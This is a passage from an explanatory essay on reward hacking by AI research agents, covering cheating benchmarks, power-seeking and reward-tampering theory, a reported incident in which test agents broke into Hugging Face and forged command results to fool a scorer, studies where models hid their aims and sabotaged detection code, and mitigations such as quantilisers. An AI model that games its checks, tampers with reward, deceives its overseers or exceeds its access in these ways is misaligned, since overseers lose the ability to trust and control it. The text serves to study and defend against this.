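IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* calls Opus 5.5 the most trustworthy model because of its score. Phan and colleagues, however, warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted. METR says GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was at least easy to see. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

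Another test produced different rates and a different order. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from a tracker run by the security company Gray Swan, which used 25 scenarios to measure reward hacking. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 4.1 per cent for Opus 5.5. On CheatBench, Grok was slightly worse than Gemini. Such rates depend heavily on the opportunities each test offers, so a research team can't use them to predict how often an agent will cheat on the team's own tasks.

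### Checks in order of use

A team with its own research agent can use the following checks, roughly in this order:

1. Before the search, run the unchanged method several times to measure the noise. Decide what counts as cheating and how to score it, since a team that chooses the rule afterwards can choose the answer it prefers.

2. Keep the score that selects the winner out of the agent's reach, and limit how much feedback it gives. Hiding the labels is not enough if the agent can submit as many guesses as it likes.

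3. Make the agent describe each method before it sees the result. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote a short paper before training, and a monitor compared it with the code. The agent then couldn't invent a justification to fit the score, and people had a readable record of what it had tried.

4. Inspect the code and logs of the leading candidates. An agent's own account of its work can't replace this, and an automated monitor should not be the only reader.

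5. Rerun the winner from new random starting points, on data that played no part in choosing it. A team that uses held-out data to pick among finalists needs a further set to test the one it picks.

6. Apply the method to a different task. New examples of the same kind may contain the same shortcut, as they did in Wen and colleagues' mathematics and coding tasks.

7. Measure important properties that the score leaves out, with enough examples to detect a loss that matters. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, detecting a three-point drop in a model that follows 70 per cent of instructions would take about 3,600 prompts instead of 200. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would usually take fewer.

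8. Try the method at full scale in the setting where people will use it. This is usually the most expensive check, so it makes sense to reserve it for methods that have passed the others. A failure here may mean that the team adapted the method badly, so one trial is seldom enough to reject it.

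## Judging the danger when an AI pursues the score by any means

A research agent that cheats usually wastes its team's time and money. The larger worry is that a score can give an agent reasons to act far outside its task, on the machines that check its work or on other people's computers. An objective such as "lower the bits per byte" ranks runs only by the number they reach, so a run that involved breaking into a server ranks as high as an honest one with the same result.

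### Why different goals call for the same means

Omohundro's argument that agents will try to preserve their final goals is one case of a wider claim. Instrumental convergence, a term from Bostrom, is the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek many of the same things along the way, including computing power, money, information and continued operation. For a research agent, the argument needs four premises:

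1. The agent has a goal that concerns outcomes, and not just how it behaves.
2. More resources, information or running time would make it more likely to achieve that goal.
3. The agent can work this out and has some way to get them.
4. The agent has no other aim that outweighs the benefit.

The goal doesn't have to be hostile, and according to the orthogonality thesis even a highly intelligent agent could have a trivial one.

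The second premise is usually true, but the benefit can be tiny. In the earlier example of an agent that chooses among noisy changes, trying 1,000 changes instead of 100 raised the expected true gain by only about 0.0004 bits per byte. An agent that cares only about the score has reason to take ten times the computing power for that. If its utility function also subtracts 0.005 bits per byte for each hour of running time, five minutes would more than cancel the extra gain, so the agent would stop much sooner. But the function subtracts only for recorded hours, so the agent loses nothing by running on a stranger's computer if the clock doesn't record that time.

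The fourth premise is the most doubtful for current language models, because their developers also train them to follow rules and avoid harm. Only experience can show whether that training influences their behavior more than a score does.

### A theorem about power

Turner, Shah and three colleagues formalized the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). An optimal policy is a way of behaving that earns as much reward as possible. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one lasting outcome, or stay on and then settle into any of three others. Four different reward values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward falls on an outcome that requires staying on. An agent that cares enough about the long run will therefore stay on for three quarters of these reward functions.

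The theorem generalises this count. If the outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, then for any starting set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and his colleagues define an agent's power in a situation as the best result it could achieve from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each outcome's reward is independent and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the best of *n* outcomes has an average reward of *n*/(*n* + 1). In the example, the agent's power is 0.5 after switching off and 0.75 after staying on.

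The theorem counts reward functions, but developers don't pick them at random. The agent switches itself off in six of the 24 orders, and a developer who wants that can choose one of the six. The theorem applies to rewards for states of the world, not to rewards for following a particular course of action, such as the one that Shah's twitching robot maximises.

The most important objection is that trained systems aren't optimal policies. The CoinRun agent ignored the coin, so a theorem about what earns the most reward would have predicted its behaviour badly. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many decision procedures that are far from optimal, as long as changing a setting can redirect them towards different outcomes. This weakens the objection, but leaves open whether training a network redirects it in the required way. The theorem gives us a reason to look for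 power-seeking in trained systems, but it doesn't predict how much we will find.

### Interfering with the reward itself

The boat in CoastRunners exploited its score without changing how the game awarded points. An agent with more freedom might change the scoring. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Tom Everitt and three colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. An agent can alter the function that computes its reward or the information that the function receives. In autoresearch, the agent could rewrite the evaluation to report a score of zero, or it could replace the validation text with a single repeated letter, which any model can learn to predict.

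Whether an agent has a reason to tamper depends on how it judges its plans. Suppose an honest plan would reach 0.95 bits per byte, and rewriting the evaluation would make it report zero. An agent that tries to minimise the number that will be reported prefers to rewrite the evaluation. An agent that judges every plan by the current evaluation function gains nothing from rewriting it, because that wouldn't improve the model. It might still replace the validation text with one repeated letter, since the current function would give the model an excellent score on that text.

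Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would tamper with its reward. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well, that its reward is the number on the box and that its reward is whatever number the camera sees. It can test them by holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If it then receives a reward of 1, it learns that the second hypothesis is right and that it can raise its reward by controlling what the camera sees.

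Their argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis about the box.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules something out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve it.
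6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable ones in any contest that it is possible to win.

A calculation shows how much bias the third assumption has to exclude. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step by behaving normally and has 1,000 steps left. If it covers the camera for one step, it loses at most 0.5. If the camera hypothesis is true, it learns how to earn an extra 0.5 on every later step, or about 500 more. The test is therefore worth making even if the agent gives that hypothesis only about one chance in 1,000.

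The danger to people comes from the agent's efforts to keep the camera. Someone might take it back, and the agent can always reduce that risk a little further by acquiring more resources to guard it. It would then be competing with people for energy and materials, and under the sixth assumption it would win.

Much of the dispute is about the argument's assumption that the agent chooses its actions by planning for reward. According to Turner, most trained networks don't do this, and the experiments on o3 showed only that a model's behaviour can shift towards what it believes its grader prefers. The third assumption is also open to question for language models, because they learn what people mean by a task before they receive any reward, which may bias them heavily towards the box. The fifth is a large step, because locks, permissions and a shortage of time can stop an agent in practice even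 when nothing in theory would. For an agent that does plan for reward over a long period and has wide freedom to act, the argument is hard to fault.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses in software. OpenAI published a technical report, and METR sent outside investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

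Each agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into a target program. Under its instructions, it could use only one specified weakness and would fail if it used anything else. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 of them communicated anyway through an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

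Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had worked out how the test generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. They hesitated to submit these flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. They spent days trying to fool the scorer, but OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have achieved a perfect score at once.

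The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and most agents had more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
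| Exploring whatever opportunities arose | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent and finding solutions for about 30 per cent, though the investigators found the two hard to separate and didn't check the classifications closely. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions, as Fortune (2026) had in July. An agent that searches for solutions is at least trying to find the right answer to its task, whereas one that studies the scorer is looking for a way to pass without it.

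The table supports one part of instrumental convergence, since two thirds of the agents wanted access and credentials that could be useful for many purposes. Self-preservation was less consistent. Several agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. Some believed they had already lost their chance of passing because they had seen the flag, and one concluded that its utility might be near zero. Even with no chance of passing, an agent that only maximised its own score would have had no reason to help the others.

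The agents also tried to tamper with the information they expected the scorer to read. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contain a forged command result. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious trial. The agents wrote openly about deceiving the automated scorer, but only rarely about deceiving people.

### Runaway proxy or badly run test

One reading of the incident is that the agents broke every limit OpenAI had set in pursuit of a proxy, passing the test. Another is that OpenAI ran the test badly and the agents did what any persistent problem-solver would do in those conditions.

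There is a lot of evidence that the test was badly run. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and the benchmark's creators think a substantial share of these are impossible by the permitted route. These 198 tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. OpenAI had also switched off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. On 27 June, for instance, a monitoring tool flagged agents in an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

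After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. The comparison changes the software and the instructions together, so it can't show which of them helps.

However, missing instructions are a poor explanation for the agents' behaviour. The agents knew the rule about the permitted weakness and discussed it at length. Many recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds, and one justified carrying on with "task impossible, peers doing it". At least one agent decided that the attack was malicious and did not take part, so the instructions were clear enough for a model to follow. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

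Poor isolation let the agents reach Hugging Face, and OpenAI's review of earlier training partly explains why they tried. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that such cheating, and attempts to probe the surrounding systems, became more common during training runs that contributed to the research model. By the time of the test, the model had practised looking for ways round a blocked task and had sometimes earned rewards for it.

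The first reading therefore explains more, though impossible tasks, long running times and contact with other agents all made the behaviour more likely. The incident still falls well short of what Cohen and colleagues describe. The agents aimed to pass a test and showed no sign of trying to secure a permanent supply of reward or stop people from interfering with it.

Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the research model, and the terms of their investigation excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI could redact the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack, and they noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

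### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat in training may also learn something more general about how to behave. Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). The researchers started with a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding exercises from Anthropic's production training, which they chose because the cheats worked on them.

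The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to do badly on unrelated safety tests. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to hide its real aims. When they asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Nothing in its training had rewarded either behaviour. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

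The researchers found that three remedies worked. They could prevent the cheating, use more varied safety training, or use inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises. With inoculation prompting, the model went on cheating in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Their explanation is that a model which breaks rules during training comes to resemble the sort of character who breaks rules, but that cheating no longer implies anything about character if the instructions permit it.

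This study shows that the generalisation can happen under conditions chosen to bring it about. The cheats were blatant, the researchers had told the model about them in advance, and the exercises allowed them. OpenAI's research model may be a milder case from ordinary development. Its agents learned a habit of getting round obstacles in training and carried it into the test, but the investigators found little sign of the hostility towards people that appeared in Anthropic's experiment. One possible reason is that the same reward can teach a model either a useful trick or to be a rule-breaker, and developers can't yet predict which.

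### How cheating spreads between agents

The agents in the ExploitGym test learned many of their cheats from each other. Google DeepMind saw something similar when it gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove and told them not to cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent found a flaw in the grader and that the exploit spread through a shared library in 27 minutes. A quarter of the agents responded by auditing the work, boycotting it or filing complaints.

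*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reported 17 controlled experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

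Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. A further experiment traced the difference to one sentence, which told the teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents saw that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see it. Agents therefore often broke an explicit rule when they were also told how the scoring worked.

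Seeing another agent's cheat had a larger effect. When the team's record showed a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Many agents still copied cheats that had been rejected. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated.

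Vaid suggests that agents may copy a cheat because the label "accepted" acts as permission, and copying was indeed much more common with that label. Vaid also suggests that a visible cheat gives agents working code for a test that no honest solution can pass, which is supported by the many agents that copied rejected cheats. In Anthropic's study, permission had a different effect: telling the model that it was allowed to cheat kept the cheating from turning into something worse. An instruction that limits harm during training could therefore encourage cheating if a team left it in place afterwards.

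The evidence that the habit of cheating carries over to new work is mixed. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. The models' weights were fixed, so what they had picked up mostly disappeared when the conversation ended. Training on such conversations might make it last, but the experiments didn't test that.

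Vaid also planted one persistent cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11 per cent of agents in the next round to 30 per cent three rounds later. Most of the early cheating must have started without the planted cheat's influence, because only six agents could see its work at first, about 3 per cent of the 191 that were free to choose. A separate experiment suggests that seeing honest agents fail can also start cheating. After seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14 per cent of agents cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.

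Warnings worked well if they came early. When a team's record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 after one honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, and to 2 after two warnings. But once the cheat was recorded as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Susceptibility also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing one. The first 14 experiments all used a single OpenAI model and programming problems with a faulty test. The high rates come from situations where honest work can't succeed, as was also true for most agents on the ExploitGym message board.

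### Christiano's gradual failure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a danger in *What failure looks like* (2019) that doesn't require any system to break a rule. Machine learning helps much more with goals people can measure and pursue by trial and error than with goals that are hard to measure, so the balance shifts toward the measurable ones. In his scenario, companies and governments become very good at persuading people but no better at helping them find out what is true. They get better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime, and at raising reported satisfaction than at improving lives.

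At first, progress on the measures comes with progress on the goals, and people benefit. When people notice a gap between the two, they add rules and better measures, which help for a time. But AI systems then optimise each new measure too, and people find it harder to judge whether the results are good. Institutions that refuse to compete this way fall behind those that do. Christiano expects people to slowly lose the ability to steer their societies, with no obvious moment at which everyone would agree to stop.

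AI research could decline in the same way without any cheating. A company might use benchmark scores and AI reviewers' verdicts to direct its agents, and see both improve every month. METR learned how much automatic tests miss only by comparing them with maintainers' judgements. If people stopped making such comparisons because they took too long, the scores and verdicts would be the only evidence left.

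Wei's verifier's law, that AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to check, supports Christiano's main premise. But institutions have long relied on imperfect measures and have often corrected them, and AI can make scrutiny easier as well as optimisation. In METR's comparison, for example, people checked a popular measure and found it inadequate. The outcome depends largely on whether AI improves such scrutiny as fast as it improves the scores, which nobody has measured.

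The second half of Christiano's essay describes a more sudden failure. Training rewards systems that appear helpful, and appearing helpful is a good way to gain influence, so training might produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They could behave well for years, until a crisis caused many of them to fail at once. The gradual failure would make this worse, because people who could no longer judge their systems' work would struggle to notice the problem.

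The two kinds of danger need different defences. Better isolation would probably have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face, and the attack left a victim and logs that investigators could study. Isolation would not help against the gradual failure Christiano describes, because every system involved would be acting within its permissions and scoring well.

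## Making an objective safer to optimise

Isolation limits what an agent can reach, but the agent still pursues the same score. Developers can also change the score and how hard the agent optimises it. Each remedy has a drawback, usually added expense, extra time or a lower score.

### Testing the metric

One way to test a metric before using it is to see how high an agent can score without doing the task. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, tried this on eight popular benchmarks for AI agents and published the results in April 2026. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the team's agent solved none of the tasks but scored 100 per cent on five of the benchmarks and about 100 per cent on a sixth. It also scored about 98 per cent on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73 per cent on OSWorld, a test of using desktop software.

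In May, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to ten benchmarks. Its automated auditor, BenchJack, found 219 flaws and scored close to 100 per cent on nine of the ten, this time including OSWorld. These results show that an agent could exploit the benchmarks, not that the models on public leaderboards did so. There has been at least one real case, though. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4 per cent on the software benchmark SWE-bench, but the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' own histories.

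Tests can also mark good work as wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six engineers reviewed each one and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of those audited. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8 per cent, they checked for features that the description didn't specify.

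OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model couldn't solve them consistently, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Even so, 59.4 per cent of 138 is 82 problems, about 16 per cent of the full set. An honest solver that failed all of them could score at most about 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent, which left little room for real progress to show.

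OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best models had already scored 80.3 per cent, so they must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks, perhaps because some of the tests were too weak to detect incomplete solutions.

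Wang and colleagues had counted SWE-bench Pro among the four better-designed benchmarks in their study. The two findings are compatible, because a test can be fairly hard to cheat and still reject correct answers. A team needs to look for both high scores achieved without any work and good work that gets low scores.

Such checks take a lot of expert work. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems before OpenAI selected the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, and they still missed the faults that the later audit found. Wang and colleagues offer a less laborious way to start, a list of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers.

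### Protecting the deciding score

A sound metric is little use if the agent can interfere with its calculation. The Berkeley exploits were possible mainly because some agents shared an environment with the program that graded them, and some graders trusted output that the agent could alter. A team can avoid both flaws by computing the deciding score on a separate machine, using data the agent never sees. AIDE²'s private grade was meant to work this way.

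A held-out score also becomes less informative each time the agent learns from it. Suppose an agent answers a test of 2,000 yes-or-no questions at random. One set of guesses will score about 50 per cent, give or take 1.1 points. If the agent submits 200 sets, the best will score about 53 per cent by luck.

The agent can do much better by using the scores to combine the sets. It can reverse the answers in every set that scored below 50 per cent, then answer each question by a majority vote of all 200 sets. Each set is now very slightly better than chance on these questions, and the vote combines these advantages to reach about 60 per cent. With 1,000 sets, it would reach about 71 per cent. Either vote would still score about 50 per cent on new questions.

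The false gain depends on the ratio of submissions to questions. With 8,000 questions, the same 200 submissions would produce a gain of about 5 points instead of 10. A team can also report scores less precisely, or announce a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than the noise. Wen and colleagues found that limits on submissions have to be strict. The most reliable protection is a final set of questions that the team uses only once. All these measures also slow an honest search, because it gets less feedback.

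Publishing a test can make it unreliable before any agent submits an answer, because models may see the solutions in training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for prior exposure to SWE-bench Verified. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about that parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, though it admits that this takes a lot of resources.

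### Penalising distance from a trusted model

Once the search begins, developers can limit the optimisation pressure. When they train a language model by reinforcement learning, they commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

objective = average proxy reward − *β* × KL

Here KL is the divergence of the new policy from the starting one, and *β* is the penalty per unit of divergence. The starting model mostly gives ordinary answers, for which the proxy is fairly reliable, so the penalty discourages the policy from moving towards answers where the proxy may be badly wrong. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(reward/*β*), then rescales the results to add up to 1. With *β* = 1, if one answer's reward is 3 points higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of about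 20.

This works well when the proxy's errors are small, but it can fail when they are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example, an answer had a starting probability of one in a million and a false score of 1,000. If ordinary answers score close to zero, a *β* of 50 raises the faulty answer's probability to about 99.8 per cent. Keeping it below 1 in 1,000 requires a *β* of about 145. At that value, an answer that really is 3 points better becomes only 2 per cent more likely, so the policy learns almost nothing useful.

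Capping the reward helps more. If no answer can earn more than 10, then even with *β* = 1 the faulty answer has a probability of only 1 or 2 per cent, but the cap would also hide any real improvement above 10 points. Another option is to penalise the chi-squared divergence, which rises much faster than KL when a rare answer becomes common. Raising the faulty answer's probability to 1 per cent adds only about 0.08 nats of KL but about 100 to the chi-squared divergence.

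### Stopping early

Developers can also stop optimising sooner. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected the gold score much as early stopping did, and gave no better gold score for the same divergence. But it is hard to know when to stop without being able to measure the true goal.

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023) used the geometry of the problem to derive a stopping rule in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. At first an optimiser can move in the direction that increases the proxy fastest, which usually improves the true reward as well. Eventually it reaches a limit on what is possible and has to move along that limit instead. In the earlier example of a team with 10 days to prepare a training run, the team reaches this limit once it has allocated all 10 days, so more tuning leaves less time for removing private emails.

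The rule treats the difference between two rewards as an angle. The angle is zero if the same changes in behaviour improve both, and 90 degrees if they are unrelated. Suppose the true reward lies within 40 degrees of the proxy. A change in behaviour is then certain to improve the true reward if it lies less than 50 degrees from the direction that raises the proxy fastest, because the two angles add up to less than 90. At 50 degrees, a step raises the proxy by about 64 per cent as much as a step of the same size in the fastest direction. The optimiser should stop when its steps raise the proxy by less than that percentage.

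The guarantee covers every true reward within the assumed angle, so the rule will often stop while the actual true reward is still rising. Using the rule also requires knowing the angle. Karwowski and colleagues tested it in small simulated environments, where they could calculate such quantities exactly, but nobody can do that for a language model's whole range of behaviour.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem using the example of an agent built to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. An ordinary maximiser would choose the plan it expected to earn the most. Taylor's quantiliser starts with a trusted distribution of plans, such as those that human traders make, ranks them by expected score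 and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

Suppose *q* is 1 per cent, and one plan in a million from the trusted distribution causes a disaster. In the worst case, every disastrous plan scores well enough to be in the top 1 per cent. Disasters then make up one millionth of all plans but one ten-thousandth of the plans the quantiliser picks from. Whatever the score's faults, no plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so

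expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm under the trusted distribution

The agent's designers only have to know that harm is rare among the plans they trust, not which plans are harmful. According to *When to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same knowledge can offer a better guarantee.

Choosing the best of *n* independent proposals has a similar guarantee, since a plan can't be chosen unless it is among the *n*. Picking the best of 100 therefore also multiplies expected harm by at most 100. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top 1 per cent has the same bound on harm and scores slightly higher on average, at about 2.7 standard deviations.

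The bound depends on several assumptions. According to a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, the designers need a policy they know is safe, and costs must never be negative. If benefits could cancel harms, half of the trusted plans might do 1 unit of harm and the other half 1 unit of good. The average harm would be zero, yet the top half by score could consist entirely of harmful plans.

The harm must also be rarer than *q* for the bound to be useful. In Vaid's experiments, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated on a programming problem with a faulty test. If those agents supplied the trusted distribution and cheating earned the highest scores, every plan in the top 1 per cent could involve cheating. Quantilisers are therefore better suited to preventing rare disasters than common forms of reward hacking.

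A long task weakens the guarantee further. An agent that picks each of ten steps from the top half of what people would do can make a particular sequence 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as it would be if people chose the steps. The designers could apply the limit to whole plans instead, but then they need a trusted distribution of whole plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that costs are independent.

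The quantiliser gives up some performance in exchange for safety. If plans' scores are normally distributed, the top 1 per cent average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, whereas the best of 10,000 plans averages about 3.9. The loss is greater for unusual ideas. If people would think of a brilliant training method once in a billion attempts, the quantiliser will find it at most once in 10 million. The limit that protects against rare disasters also applies to rare discoveries, which are often what people want from a research agent.

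Nobody has a good general way to choose *q*. *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to estimate the expected harm of the trusted distribution and how much risk to accept. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) sets a similar threshold by hand and asks when an agent could adjust it from experience.

### Treating the objective as uncertain

All the remedies so far leave the agent with a fixed score. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, has the agent treat the score as evidence of what its designers want. Designers choose a score that leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. The agent can therefore give each possible goal a probability, based on how well the score would have served that goal in those situations. In an unfamiliar situation, these goals may favour different actions, and the agent can act cautiously.

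Suppose a team wrote the recipe function *U* when none of its recipes leaked private emails. *U* gives leaks no weight, but the agent can't infer from this whether the team minds them, because leaks could not have affected any choice the team was considering. A new recipe leaks emails but saves five hours, which are worth 0.025 at *w* = 0.005. The agent thinks it equally likely that a leak reduces the recipe's value to the team by 0.1 or not at all. Running the recipe would gain 0.025 and lose 0.05 on average, so the agent rejects it, although it would accept it if it used *U* alone.

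The agent might do better to ask about leaks before choosing. In an assistance game, a person and an agent share a true reward, but only the person knows what it is. If the agent asks, half the time it will learn that leaks don't matter and gain 0.025, so asking is worth 0.0125 on average, or two and a half hours of running time. As Liu and colleagues note, this arrangement can remove the incentive to deceive people, because the agent does well only if it gives them what they want.

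Both approaches need a model of how people's instructions and choices relate to their goals. If that model is wrong, the agent may become confident in a goal that nobody has, and stop asking. The agent also needs a concept of whatever matters to people, since it can't be uncertain about whether leaks are bad if it has no concept of private information. Even when the agent does ask, people can tell it whether they mind a leak, but they may not know which of two untested research directions will turn out better.

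### Optimising for the worst plausible goal

Designers can also train an agent for many possible goals without estimating how likely each one is. Liu and colleagues start with every true reward that has a given correlation *r* with the proxy, measured on the behaviour of a trusted starting policy. They train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of these rewards. This amounts to maximising their proven lower bound on true improvement instead of the proxy.

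In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, an ordinary optimiser would choose the policy with the larger proxy gain, even though that policy might lower the true reward. Liu and colleagues' method would choose the other policy, which is certain to raise the true reward.

The method was tested in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and tomato watering, and in training a language model from feedback. Each proxy differed from the true reward in a known way. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy rewarded speed while the true reward counted commuting time. The pandemic proxy left out political costs. The baseline was ORPO, an earlier method that penalises the chi-squared distance from the starting policy.

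The new method did better than ORPO under the worst-case reward and remained competitive under the true reward. The first result is partly expected, since the new method trains for the worst case and ORPO doesn't. Better evidence comes from the traffic and pandemic simulations, where the researchers drew 1,000 possible rewards at each of several correlations. The new method had the highest average and the lowest variation across a wide range of correlations. Some of ORPO's weakness came from poor estimates of how far the policy had moved, and training the estimator more thoroughly improved ORPO as well.

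A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It shows people which weights would hurt the policy most, so they can see where their proxy is vulnerable. Its advantage shrank when the true reward included features absent from training. A team that forgot about private emails would be in this situation.

Users of either version must choose *r*, and there is no principled way to do so. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each simulation and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. A low value protects against more possible goals but makes less use of the proxy. The method also needs a good starting policy. For behaviour that the starting policy never shows, the worst plausible reward can be arbitrarily low, which should steer the agent away from it. In practice, this depends on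 an accurate estimate of how far the policy has moved from the starting policy, and some trained policies still showed such behaviour. The researchers excluded those runs from the worst-case results and reported separately how often the behaviour occurred.

### Whether the measures can keep up

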